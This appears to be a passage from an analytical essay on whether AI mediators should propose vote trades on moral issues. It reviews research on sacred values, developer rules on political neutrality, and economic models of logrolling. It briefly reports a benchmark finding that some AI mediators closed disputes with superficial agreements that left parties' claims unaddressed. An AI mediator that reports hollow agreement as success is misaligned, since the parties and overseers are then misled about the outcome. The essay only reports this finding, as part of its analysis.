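Suppose a legislator gives up defendants' right to a lawyer in return for a new bridge in her district. The loss falls on the defendants. C also loses from the deal between A and B, but only a little. Many people think no number of bridges could justify taking away a fair trial.

In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), the philosopher Avishai Margalit calls a deal rotten if it establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, meaning one of cruelty and humiliation. He thinks people should refuse such deals whatever the consequences. One example is the bargain over slavery in the US Constitution, which the states struck without asking the people they enslaved. But Margalit deliberately keeps the category narrow. He accepts that people may give up some justice for the sake of peace, and trading votes on assisted dying would pass his test.

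Richard Bellamy, a political theorist, makes a broader objection to trading in *Liberalism and Pluralism* (1999). He argues that traders treat moral values as if they were tastes with a price. But he also rejects the fifth view's solution, criticising "trimmers" for keeping divisive values off the agenda. He wants people to negotiate by giving reasons that their opponents might come to accept.

The argument from rights also depends on some agreement about which rights exist, because a mediator who promises never to trade away a right still has to know whose account of rights to follow. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off*, for example, describes the abortion debate as a conflict between people who hold a woman's right to choose sacred and people who hold a fetus's right to life sacred.

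### Offers that insult people

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) studies taboo trade-offs, in which someone weighs a sacred value against money or another ordinary good. It draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that part of having some commitments is refusing to put a price on them. A father who works out how much money he would want for his daughter has already failed her, even if he never sells her.

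In one experiment, students from campus political groups rated their outrage at various transactions on a seven-point scale. Taboo transactions, such as buying votes or adoption rights, averaged 4.5, while routine ones, such as buying a house, averaged 2.7. Libertarians were barely annoyed by the taboo transactions, but the experiment included only 12 libertarians.

In another experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager who could pay $1 million for a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or spend the money on equipment and salaries. Outrage averaged 1.5 when Robert quickly chose to save Johnny, and about 3.4 when he made the same choice after long thought. Other participants read a version in which Robert had one liver for two dying boys. Tetlock and colleagues call this a tragic trade-off, because both sides are sacred. In this version, long thought reduced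 outrage from 4.4 to 3.2.

If an AI mediator lists what each party might accept in exchange for giving up a sacred value, people may be angry that it did the calculation, even if it then recommends against the deal. Tetlock and colleagues asked about a human manager, though, and people may judge software differently.

Outrage does not prove that a trade is wrong. Health services have limited budgets, and $1 million of equipment might save more than one child. But a mediator needs the parties to keep talking, so it has a practical reason to avoid offers that disgust them.

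### Peace deals for Israelis and Palestinians

The participants had nothing to lose from Robert's decision. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed people with far more at stake: 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

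Everyone in the experiments opposed the compromises on offer. Some were also "moral absolutists", who rejected any exchange however much it would benefit their people. About 46% of the settlers took this position on giving up land, as did 54% of the students on Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return. Roughly four-fifths of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

Each person responded to one of three versions of a peace deal, chosen at random. One version contained only the compromise, another added a material incentive, and the last added a symbolic concession by the other side. Each group took part in two experiments with different deals. These are three of the six:

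| Group | Compromise | Added incentive | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
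| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The US and the EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The incentive reduced anger and support for violent opposition among settlers and students who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect. Absolutists in all three groups became angrier and more supportive of violence. In the other experiment with settlers, the incentive was a life free from war and terrorism instead of cash, and absolutists still reacted worse than they did to the compromise alone.

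Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. Among absolutist students, the odds of intense anger fell by almost half. Among absolutist settlers, the odds of strong support for violence fell by about three-quarters, although the change in their average support was only borderline significant. The concessions added little of practical value. Under the settlers' deal, for example, Israel was already taking in no refugees, so the Palestinians gave up only the claim. The concessions also didn't make people more confident that the deal would work.

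The deals were hypothetical, and Ginges and colleagues measured feelings and predictions instead of votes. A settler who is less furious about a treaty may still vote against it.

Later research has extended the finding to other countries. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes the anthropologist Scott Atran, who worked on the 2007 study. He reports that his group also studied Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians, and that incentives can backfire even for values that were not originally religious, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. However, a 2010 study of Iran's nuclear programme by Morteza Dehghani and colleagues found the effect in only a small part of the Iranian public.

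Much of this evidence comes from one network of researchers, and independent repeats of the 2007 design are scarce. Studies with other designs have had more mixed results. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* tested whether information about the losses from continued conflict would change Israelis' attitudes, and found only partial support. Information about a concrete threat to the future of democracy could change the attitudes of non-religious Israelis, but the effect of such messages depended on the audience. Even *What Sustains Wars*, a recent review from Atran's group that warns against trying to buy off committed fighters, accepts that groups also weigh costs and benefits when they compete for power and resources.

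### Do people mean it?

A party may call an issue sacred to get a better deal, or without having thought very hard about it. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, asked 50 students about 13 acts, such as cutting down an old-growth forest. The students called 57% of the acts unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. When asked to imagine exceptions, they found one for about half of these, but withdrew only about 10% of their absolute answers.

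Questioning worked better in a later experiment. Absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% on the issues people had to reconsider, and hardly changed on the rest. People also became more flexible when the harm was unlikely. In a test about genetically engineered wheat, participants who insisted that only zero harm was acceptable still approved the wheat 43% of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in 10 million. They approved it about 8% of the time when the chance of harm was one in ten.

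Baron and Leshner call these values "strong opinions, weakly held." This slightly overstates their results, since most absolute answers survived questioning. Baron and Leshner also don't think people are merely posturing. Their evidence supports asking people about exceptions, but it doesn't show that everyone would give up these values for a large enough benefit.

It also matters who took part in the studies. Most participants were students answering questions about dolphins, forests and factories owned by other people. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and the political scientist Robert Axelrod contrast such volunteers with the random samples of Israelis and Palestinians, who were deeply involved in the conflict they were asked about.

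Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009), in *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations*, studied what people do when refusing a deal is expensive. In the study, 212 business students negotiated in pairs over logging on land sacred to a Native American tribe. Before the talks, some students wrote passionately about their principles, and others only described their plan. If the talks failed, the dispute would go to court.

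When both sides expected to do well in court, 21% of the pairs who had written about principles failed to agree, compared with 4% of the other pairs. When both sides expected to do badly, all the pairs who had written about principles reached a deal. Tenbrunsel and colleagues suggest that some issues are "pseudo-sacred", meaning people stand firm on them only when they have a good alternative to a deal.

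Tenbrunsel and colleagues also discuss a kinder explanation. A tribe that expects to lose all four of its groves in court may save more sacred land by giving up one, sacrificing part of a sacred value to protect the rest. The students were also playing roles, so the experiment is weak evidence of what members of a tribe would do.

On many public issues, only one side can refuse to compromise without risking what it wants. If talks about assisted dying in England and Wales fail, the existing ban stays. Opponents who call the issue non-negotiable therefore lose nothing, while supporters who refuse every compromise may get no change.

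### Money, recognition and moral trades

A mediator should first find out, without making an offer, who would refuse any exchange. Baron and Leshner asked whether an act would be acceptable if the benefits were great enough, or unacceptable no matter how great they were. A policy assistant could put this question to each person privately and then ask about possible exceptions. If someone still refuses, it should not offer money or other material benefits for the concession. Compensation may work well for the neighbours of a new airport, but it would probably make these people more hostile.

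The mediator can still look for recognition or an apology. Ginges and colleagues quote Ghazi Hamad, then a Hamas spokesman, as saying in 2006 that if Israel apologised for the Palestinians' "tragedy in 1948", talks about the right of return could follow. In *Negotiating the Sacred*, Shapiro (2019) recommends separating the sacred part of a dispute from the secular part, respecting the other side's story about what is sacred, negotiating within their worldview and breaking the issue into solvable problems.

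Who voices disagreement may also matter. In *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, researchers scanned the brains of supporters of a radical Islamist group in Barcelona. Areas associated with weighing costs were less active when participants considered fighting for sacred values than for ordinary ones. But, at least in participants who were sensitive to their peers' views, one of these areas became active when they saw that their peers disagreed with them. The researchers think this could make people more flexible about how they defend a sacred value. This indirect evidence suggests that a mediator should let people hear from doubters on their own side.

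The emotions people express may also affect whether others concede. *Interpersonal effects of expressed anger and sorrow in morally charged negotiation* reports that negotiators who saw the issue as moral conceded less to an angry face and more to a sad one. An AI mediator might help by calming people down. In Hale and Gratch's dispute over a basketball jersey, the average score for negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after the AI's messages, while human mediators produced no significant drop, although a dispute over a jersey is a mild test.

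Symbolic concessions, like group statements, do not decide a yes-or-no vote. Supporters of assisted dying could write into their bill that a disabled person's life is worth as much as anyone else's, and opponents could publicly acknowledge that current law leaves some patients to suffer. Both gestures might reduce the losers' anger, whichever side lost.

A mediator might therefore consider a full moral-for-moral trade. For example, opponents of abortion could accept the existing abortion law in return for an end to the death penalty. Some evidence suggests that people would find this less offensive than a payment. Participants tolerated Robert's choice between two boys, especially when he thought about it for a long time. In another of Baron and Leshner's experiments, people had to choose between cuts to two programmes they considered protected. In about two-thirds of cases, they did not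 think it immoral to cut either one.

But in those experiments one person weighed two values they could recognise as important, whereas in a political trade each camp has to accept a law it considers wrong. The concessions that Ginges and colleagues tested also required little in practice, while this trade would decide who lives and who dies. None of these experiments shows that people would accept such a trade, so the case for exchanging recognition is much stronger than the case for exchanging moral laws.

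### What AI developers' rules allow

Some researchers would not let an AI system make such decisions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) proposes that AI should not make judgments or reach conclusions for the participants at any stage. Under this proposal, a system can show people that they already agree, but it should not write the consensus for them. The Habermas Machine would break this rule because it drafts the group's statement.

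The argument is that an AI system has no vote, does not live under the law it recommends and cannot lose office for getting it wrong. This is a good reason to leave the decision to people, but a weaker reason to stop an AI system from making suggestions. Outside human mediators often have no vote either, and we don't usually object when they propose a deal.

AI developers have published rules for how their models should handle contested questions. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. When OpenAI revised the document in 2025, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explained that models should answer politically and culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully, "without promoting any particular agenda". In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the rules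 in that version, which include taking an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Both are "user-level" rules, meaning defaults that the people deploying or using the model can change.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Anthropic's *Claude new constitution* says the company wants Claude to show judgment and sensitivity in real decisions, including where there is moral uncertainty, but accepts that Claude's answers may not always follow the document. The constitution compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on every side. By default, Claude should give balanced information and keep its own opinions to itself on questions where informed people disagree because of their values, such as the ethics of abortion. The constitution also warns against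 false balance where the evidence is clear.

The companies have tested whether their models follow rules like these. In October 2025, OpenAI reported results from about 500 prompts on 100 topics. According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, OpenAI checked whether ChatGPT expressed political opinions as its own, amplified a user's emotional language or covered only one side. The article criticizes OpenAI for never defining bias. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias, but that percentage counts all answers, and most were not about politics.

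In November 2025, Anthropic tested models on 1,350 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair were for similar help but took opposite political sides. A Claude model graded the responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the two sides evenly in 94% of pairs, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

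Both tests concern how a model talks to one person about one subject. A mediator could pass them and still propose that one camp give up its position on abortion in return for a tax cut, as long as it was equally willing to propose the reverse. The companies' rules on political balance do not settle whether a mediator should propose such trades, so a government that wants to keep certain issues out of any exchange would have to write that instruction itself.

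### Systems that report disagreement

An AI system can also decline to settle an issue and describe the disagreement instead. Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026) present such a system for policymakers in *KITA AI*. They designed it around needs United Nations staff had expressed, and it treats a failure to agree as a result worth reporting.

A user enters a policy question, and a language model proposes a list of people the policy would affect, each with a background and a set of values. The user can also choose the list. Copies of a language model then play these people in a debate with formal rules. Each proposal must include a supporting argument, and each objection must quote the argument it attacks. The system treats unanswered objections as conceded. A proposal survives only if the participants resolve the arguments against it. The final report shows what each position would mean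 under several value systems, along with measures such as the UN's development goals.

On assisted dying, a report like this could separate the objections that better safeguards would resolve from those that no safeguard would. Ministers would then know which objections they could negotiate over.

But every participant in the debate is simulated. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that the output carries the biases of the underlying models, that it is not a consultation with the public, and that experts need to interpret it. They also point out that a voice missing from the first list cannot be recovered later. The rule about unanswered objections creates another risk, because a model might concede a point that a real believer would keep defending. The paper describes running the system on past policy debates to see whether it reproduces the outcome, but gives no accuracy figures.

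Reporting disagreement still has a clear advantage over rewarding agreement. *ProMediConv* (2026), a test of AI mediators in legal disputes, found that some mediators ended the conversation with a superficial agreement that left some of the parties' claims unaddressed. As the number of parties grew, mediators did worse on a measure that tracked each party's position, but their overall success rate stayed about the same, so that rate alone would not have revealed the problem.

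A group can also decide in advance that disagreement is an acceptable result. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) offers a checklist for organisers, which includes whether they expect agreement or disagreement, whether the participants would accept either as legitimate, and what democratic means, such as a vote, are available for reaching that result. A mediator could use these questions at the start, before anyone knows who will be disappointed.

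### What happens to an issue that nobody may trade

Leaving an issue alone keeps the existing law. If a mediator bars X and Y from any exchange, the three blocs are left with "neither passes", which is C's favourite outcome. C could get everything it wants by persuading the mediator that both issues are sacred.

The political theorist Stephen Holmes examined this problem in a 1988 essay on "gag rules", which take a subject off the agenda. He sees benefits in them, since people who agree not to fight over religion, for example, can cooperate on other things. But he also recognises that gag rules are rarely neutral. From 1836 to 1844, the US House of Representatives refused to discuss petitions against slavery. The rule spared members some furious arguments, and it helped slaveholders, because slavery would stay legal unless the law changed.

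Which side benefits depends on what the law is when discussion stops. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the US Supreme Court took much of abortion law out of legislators' hands for almost 50 years and fixed in place a rule that supporters of abortion rights wanted. A mediator who left assisted dying alone today would help its opponents in England and Wales and its supporters in Belgium.

Leaving things as they are may do more harm than it seems to. Baron and Leshner asked people about choices such as whether to run a vaccination programme that would kill some children but save many more from a disease. People with more protected values tended to tolerate fewer deaths from the vaccine, even when refusing it meant more deaths overall. A mediator who avoids a moral issue could make the same mistake by worrying about the harm a new law might do and overlooking the harm the present law does.

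Somebody also has to decide which issues qualify. Suppose any member of a group can remove an issue from bargaining by calling it sacred. If each person calls 57% of issues sacred, as Baron and Leshner's students did, and people choose independently, the chance that three people all leave an issue open is 0.43 × 0.43 × 0.43, or about 8%. In practice people's choices overlap, so more issues would stay open, but a large group would still have little left to trade.

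Supporters of the fifth view can avoid part of the problem by keeping an issue out of exchanges while leaving it on the agenda. Britain's Parliament did something like this with assisted dying. Members voted by conscience, so party managers could not demand a vote on the bill in exchange for something else, but the issue still came to a vote. A policy assistant could likewise exclude such issues from its packages and ask for a separate vote on each.

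Voting on these issues separately brings back the risk that one group loses every time. An assistant choosing which issues to keep out of exchanges could at least apply the same test to both sides and publish the list before anyone knows what they might gain by adding to it.

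## Does trading leave the whole group better off?

The third view depends on the claim that vote trades help the traders more, in total, than they hurt everyone else. A deal that A and B both like does not prove this, because C did not agree to it.

With the original payoffs, trading leaves the whole group better off. When A and B pass both issues, each gains 4 and C loses 2, so the group's total rises by 6. C's loss is a third-party cost, a loss that a bargain imposes on people outside it. The total rises because A and B each care five times as much about their favourite issue as anyone cares about stopping it.

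Now replace the 5 with a number *h*. If both issues pass, A and B get *h* − 1 each and C still loses 2. The group's total is

2 × (*h* − 1) − 2 = 2*h* − 4.

A and B will trade whenever *h* is above 1, but the total rises only when *h* is above 2.

| *h* | A and B each get | C gets | Group total | Do A and B trade? |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | −3 | No |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −2 | −1 | Yes |
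| 5 | 4 | −2 | 6 | Yes |

When *h* is between 1 and 2, A and B make the trade and the group as a whole is worse off. A mediator who sees them agree can tell that *h* is above 1, but not whether it is above 2.

The range of harmful bargains is wider in larger groups. Suppose each of 101 people has a project that is worth *h* to them and causes each other person a loss of 1. Any 51 of them can pass their own projects as a package. Each of the 51 loses 50 from the others' projects, so they all agree if *h* is above 50. But each project causes a total loss of 100, so the package harms the group if *h* is between 50 and 100. Buchanan and Tullock noticed the same problem in their example of a township of farmers.

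### When everyone trades and everyone loses

C might hope to recover its loss by joining the next trade. Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, showed that this can leave everyone worse off. In their best-known example, three voters (here called P, Q and R) decide six issues. The numbers show what each voter gains or loses if an issue passes:

| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issue 4 | Issue 5 | Issue 6 | Total if all pass |
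|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| R | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 2 |

With separate votes, every issue passes 2–1 and each voter gets 2.

Q badly wants to stop issue 2, and R badly wants to stop issue 1. Q therefore trades a vote on issue 1 for R's vote on issue 2. R now has two votes against issue 1 and Q has two against issue 2, so both issues fail. P and Q then make the same kind of trade on issues 3 and 4, and P and R do so on issues 5 and 6.

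| After each step | P | Q | R | Group total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate votes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Q and R trade, and issues 1 and 2 fail | −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| P and Q trade, and issues 3 and 4 fail | −2 | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| P and R trade, and issues 5 and 6 fail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each trade makes both traders better off by 2, because each avoids a loss of 4 and gives up a gain of 2. But the third voter loses 6. Each voter takes part in two trades, gaining 4 in total, and is left out of one, losing 6, so they all end up with 0 instead of 2.

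Nobody can avoid this by refusing to trade. If P stays out, Q and R will still make their deal, and P will end up with −4. Whatever the others do, each voter does better by trading, even though all three would prefer a ban on trading.

The trades benefit both traders only because each gives the other a pivotal vote, one that reverses a result. If a trade changed the result on just one issue, the traders would have to disagree about that issue, since moving a vote between two people who agree changes nothing. One of them would then be worse off, so a second result has to change to compensate that trader.

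Outsiders tend to lose because a pivotal vote comes from the winning side, so each trade overturns two majority decisions. Suppose a group of 11 splits 6–5 on an issue, and one of the six gives a vote to one of the five. Of the nine outsiders, five wanted the original result and four wanted the new one. If they all care equally, they lose more than they gain from the trade.

Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading is probably good for society, while systematic trading can harm everyone. Their example doesn't support the first claim, since even one trade lowers the total from 6 to 4. Occasional trades help only if the traders care much more than the people they outvote.

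### How often do trades help?

*Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (Jones, 2024) estimates how often this happens. In the main model, 11 people vote on two issues, and two of them can swap a vote on one issue for a vote on the other. Everyone knows how opinions are spread across the population, but not what any other individual wants. A trade may therefore achieve nothing, because the partner already agrees or the vote isn't close.

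Jones first worked out which trades sensible voters would offer. When support and opposition are evenly balanced, these voters give up their vote on the issue they care about less. Jones then calculated which of these trades would raise the expected total across all 11 people.

Whether trading leaves the whole group better off depends on how strongly people feel. In the table, a person's stake in an issue runs from 0 (no interest) to 1 (the strongest possible feeling). The third column, which follows from Jones's formulas, shows how far apart a trader's two stakes must be for the trade to help the group.

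| Strength of feeling | Average stake | Gap needed between a trader's two stakes | Trades that help the group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All strengths equally common | 0.50 | 0.67 | 11% |
| Mostly weak | 0.33 | 0.40 | 24.5% |
| Mostly strong | 0.67 | 1.07 | 0% |

In the top row, a trader's stakes average 2/3 on the issue they care about more and 1/3 on the other. If a trade reverses both results, each trader gains the gap between these stakes, about 1/3, so the two gain 2/3 together. The outsiders lose a net 1/2 on each issue, or 1 in total, so the average trade of this kind leaves the group worse off by 1/3. In the bottom row, no trade helps, because the gap would have to be larger than 1, which is impossible.

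This counts against trading on the most divisive issues, where many people on both sides have strong feelings. Trading did much better when half the voters strongly opposed each issue and the other half barely supported it. About 95% of trades then helped the group. Buchanan and Tullock's argument from intensity describes this situation. But the benefit shrank when Jones let everyone trade instead of just one pair.

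Jones also used real opinions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running US survey. Respondents had rated their views on government action against inequality and on government regulation, using a seven-point scale. In an imaginary committee of people with these views, about 38.5% of trades would help the group, a higher share than in any of the evenly balanced cases. Most trades would still do harm. This example covers only one pair of issues, and people's views on the two were closely related.

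These percentages count trades without considering how much each one helps or harms the group, so a few very good trades could outweigh many slightly harmful ones. Jones points out that the trades that help the group are also the ones that benefit the traders most. People could therefore do less damage by trading only when they have a lot to gain. The model adds up different people's gains and losses, allows only one-for-one swaps and, in its main version, assumes traders ignore later deals.

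Jones's most important assumption for an AI mediator is that traders know nothing about each other. A mediator that had questioned all 11 people could pick out the trades that help the group and decline to suggest the rest. Jones's results are therefore better evidence about what people would do on their own than about what a well-informed mediator could achieve. The results still show that a mediator should not assume a trade is good for the group just because two people want it.

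### Why votes are not like other goods

Votes are too different from ordinary goods for vote trading to work like a market, where goods tend to go to the people who value them most, though supporters of trading often make this comparison. As Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012) explain in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, a vote can't be divided and is useful only for influencing a decision. Its value also depends on how many votes everyone else has, and can jump from nothing to a great deal when one more vote would change the majority.

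In the earlier example, where Bob would lose 30 from a proposal that Ann and Alex support, no single price makes the number of votes for sale equal to the number people want to buy. At any price between 0 and 30, Bob wants to buy exactly one vote. Once he has it, he controls the decision and the remaining vote is worthless, so its owner also wants to sell. Above 30, both Ann and Alex want to sell, but Bob won't buy. If votes are free, Bob wants one, but nobody has a reason to offer it.

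Casella and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring supply and demand to match only on average. In the equilibrium they describe, only the two people who care most ever try to buy. Each wants enough votes for a majority or none at all, and everyone else offers to sell. Whenever any trade takes place, one person ends up controlling the decision, so the market is effectively an auction for that control.

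The dictator cares a lot about the issue, but no one else has any influence over the result. In the model, each person is equally likely to favour either option. With nine voters and majority rule, each has about a 64% chance of getting their way. With a dictator, the other eight get their way only when they agree with the dictator, which is half the time. The average chance across all nine people, including the dictator, falls to 56%.

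A market can still leave the group better off overall if one person has far more at stake than the rest. In a group of 501, that person's stake must be at least about 20 times the average stake of everyone except the two people with the most at stake. Casella and colleagues prove that the market always does worse than majority rule once the group is large enough.

They tested the theory at the California Institute of Technology in 2009, with students in groups of five or nine. In each round, the students had two minutes to buy and sell votes before a decision that was worth a different amount to each of them. Prices started too high and fell with experience. At first, dictators emerged less often than predicted, but in small groups with experienced players they appeared in 80% of rounds. The effect on the group's total earnings closely matched the theory.

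Knowing which side is the minority doesn't make the market for votes work better. Casella and Macé describe a model in which the minority buys enough votes to win too often. In very large groups, it wins half the time, however small it is. An experiment with three people on one side and two on the other confirmed that the minority won too often and that the group did worse than under majority rule. In the same experiment, only bargaining between the two sides' leaders improved on majority rule.

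### When votes divide power

Trading is much more likely to leave the whole group better off when the losing side still gets something. In a power-sharing system, each side's influence is proportional to its share of the vote, as when parties win parliamentary seats in proportion to their votes. A party gains a little by moving from 40% to 41%, just as it does by moving from 50% to 51%, so every vote has some value and none decides everything.

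Xefteris and Ziros (2017), in *Strategic Vote Trading in Power Sharing Systems*, studied a two-party election in a power-sharing system where people could trade votes for money. Voters with weaker preferences sell their votes to voters with stronger ones. On average, every voter is at least as well off when trading is allowed as when it is banned.

This is because other people's trades are as likely to help your party as to hurt it. Someone who never trades therefore expects the same result as under a ban, and people who trade expect to do at least as well. In the three-bloc example, by contrast, C knows that any deal between A and B will hurt it.

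This result depends on nobody knowing which side is larger or how strongly others feel. In a companion paper, *Vote Trading under Complete Information*, Xefteris and Ziros (2017) assume that everyone knows everyone's preferences. Only the strongest supporter of each party then buys votes, and everybody else sells. In a large electorate, the parties' shares depend only on how much those two people care. If their stakes are 30 and 10, the vote splits 75% to 25%, even if nine voters in ten prefer the party that gets 25%. In this version, trading can raise or lower the group's total.

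The same paper explains why nobody would trade under simple majority rule if preferences were public. A buyer on the losing side would do better to sell, and then the winning side would have no rival to outbid. If the bidding produced a tie, either buyer could win by bidding slightly more.

In *Vote trading in power-sharing systems*, Tsakas, Xefteris and Ziros (2018) compared vote trading under power-sharing and majority rule in a laboratory. Trading raised total welfare under power-sharing in every version they tried, but not under majority rule. Many participants still lost consistently under power-sharing, which the theory had not predicted.

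These more hopeful results do not apply to an ordinary vote on an indivisible issue. On the assisted dying bill, eight switched votes would have achieved nothing for its supporters, a ninth would have changed the result, and a tenth would have added nothing. A mediator therefore can't use evidence from power-sharing to defend a trade over such a bill.

A lottery could recreate some of the conditions of power-sharing. If a bill with 49% of the vote had a 49% chance of becoming law, each extra vote would slightly raise its chance of passing. The argument for trading would then apply to people's expected gains, if they were equally uncertain about one another. But the group would first have to accept that a law might pass against the majority's wishes.

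### Could everyone bargain together?

Casella and Macé reviewed six decades of research and concluded that neither vote swaps nor vote markets reliably improve on separate majority votes. Trading can help only under restrictive assumptions. They were more hopeful about storable votes and similar rules. Jones's later results mostly support this view.

Casella and Palfrey (2015), in *Trading Votes for Votes*, similarly found that vote swaps between pairs of voters improve welfare only under specific conditions. In their 2021 laboratory study, which has the same main title, people often collected extra votes on issues they cared about even when those votes changed nothing. A large share of the trades had no effect on anyone's earnings.

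Defenders of trading reply that Riker and Brams allowed only two people to trade at a time. When P, Q and R have all fallen to 0, they could agree to return every vote and get 2 each again. Casella and Macé accept that if groups of any size can trade, an outcome that is worse for everyone cannot last, because the whole group would agree to change it. There is always some series of trades that leads to an outcome with no Pareto improvement left, although some series never end.

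This guarantee is much weaker than it sounds. Suppose that after their first deal, Q and R make another: R helps Q defeat issue 3, and Q helps R defeat issue 6. Only issues 4 and 5 now pass. Q and R get 5 each, and P gets −8. This outcome passes the test because no further trade can help everyone involved, but the group's total has fallen from 6 to 2. P can't trade votes for a better outcome, because P's side has already lost the other four issues and its votes on them are worthless.

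Bargaining together protects people better if they can also pay each other. In the three-bloc example with *h* = 1.5, A and B each gain 0.5 from the deal and C loses 2. If these numbers are money, C could offer A and B 0.75 each to drop the deal. All three would prefer this to the deal, and the harmful trade would not go ahead. *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency* (2023) studies an arrangement like this, in which committee members keep their own votes but jointly make enforceable promises of payments that depend on the final decision.

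C would still have reason to complain, because it would be paying 1.5 to keep a result that separate votes would have given it for nothing. A and B would also have learned that threatening a harmful deal is profitable. On some moral issues, an offer of money would anger the people it was meant to satisfy. A mediator can avoid rewarding the threat by comparing every proposal with what each person would get from separate votes, rather than with the deal others threaten to make.

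## What legislatures show about bundled issues

Legislators have traded votes and combined issues for centuries, but nobody keeps a record of the deals, so it is hard to check whether they resemble the ones in these models. Guerrero and Matter (2016), in *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading*, explain that both sides want to hide a trade because their voters and allies expect them to vote for what they believe in.

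A roll call, the public list of how each member voted, is not enough to establish whether legislators traded votes. A legislator from bloc A who votes for Y may be doing so in exchange for support on X, but may also have changed their mind, obeyed party leaders or liked Y all along. Researchers therefore look for patterns that trading explains better than these alternatives do.

### Looking for hidden trades

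The economist Thomas Stratmann made some of the best-known early attempts to detect vote trading among legislators. Researchers can partly predict a legislator's vote from facts about the district, such as how many farmers live there. In *The Effects of Logrolling on Congressional Voting*, Stratmann (1992) tested whether the unpredicted parts of members' votes on different questions were linked, as they would be if members were trading support. He also allowed for ideology that the data did not capture, and found signs of trading on some votes but not on others.

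*Logrolling in the US Congress* (Stratmann, 1995) examined votes on subsidies for farms, cities and organised labour. Vote trading among these interests was widespread and led many Democrats to change their votes. The Democratic Party helped to arrange the deals, and the coalitions were quite stable. But Stratmann's method can only test for deals that the researcher already suspects, so it cannot show how common vote trading is overall.

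Cohen and Malloy, in *Friends in High Places*, used university ties to look for vote trading more widely. They collected about 650,000 votes by 209 US senators between 1989 and 2008 and matched bills to the industries they affected. If senators trade votes, a senator should be most willing to help a former schoolmate when the bill doesn't matter to the senator's own state.

In one study, senators became about five percentage points more likely to vote for a bill when the share of their schoolmates who had a stake in it and voted for it rose by a typical amount (one standard deviation). The influence of schoolmates was nearly twice as large on bills that did not affect industries in the senator's state, and more than twice as large on close votes.

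Cohen and Malloy found that schoolmates who had no stake in a bill had no influence on the senator's vote. This is good evidence that schoolmates don't vote together simply because they think alike, since shared opinions should have made those votes match as well.

Guerrero and Matter did not need to know who was friends with whom. They analysed more than nine million votes over 40 years in both chambers of Congress, in four steps:

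1. They estimated each legislator's views from votes with wide margins, where a trade would achieve little.
2. They used these views to predict how each legislator would vote when the margin was five votes or fewer.
3. They flagged each "yes" that the prediction made unlikely, and noted who had sponsored the bill.
4. They counted an apparent trade when two legislators had each cast such a vote for the other's bill and both stood to gain.

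Some exchanges of this kind will happen by accident. Guerrero and Matter therefore simulated thousands of Congresses in which legislators departed from their expected votes at random. Their index of trading is

(*t* − *t*₀)/(1 − *t*₀),

where *t* measures how often legislators returned each other's unexpected votes and *t*₀ is the average in the simulations. Zero means no more exchange than chance would produce, and 1 is the maximum. The index averaged 0.019 in the Senate and 0.008 in the House of Representatives over the range where they could detect trading. Both figures are small but above zero.

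| Apparent trades | Senate | House |
|---|---:|---:|
| Legislators who took part | 37% | 31% |
| Bills affected | 6% | 2% |
| Share of all votes | 0.07% | 0.05% |
| Share of traded votes that crossed party lines | 63% | 42% |
| Average time between the two votes | 4.8 years | 4.2 years |

The method would miss many trades, since it looks only at "yes" votes in very close contests and ignores packages and deals that legislators make before a bill reaches the floor. It would also count some coincidences as trades. The table is therefore better evidence that a broad group of legislators trades occasionally than of exactly how much they trade. Apparent trades within and across parties fell sharply in recent Congresses as the parties moved further apart, so a mediator may find the fewest willing traders where division is worst.

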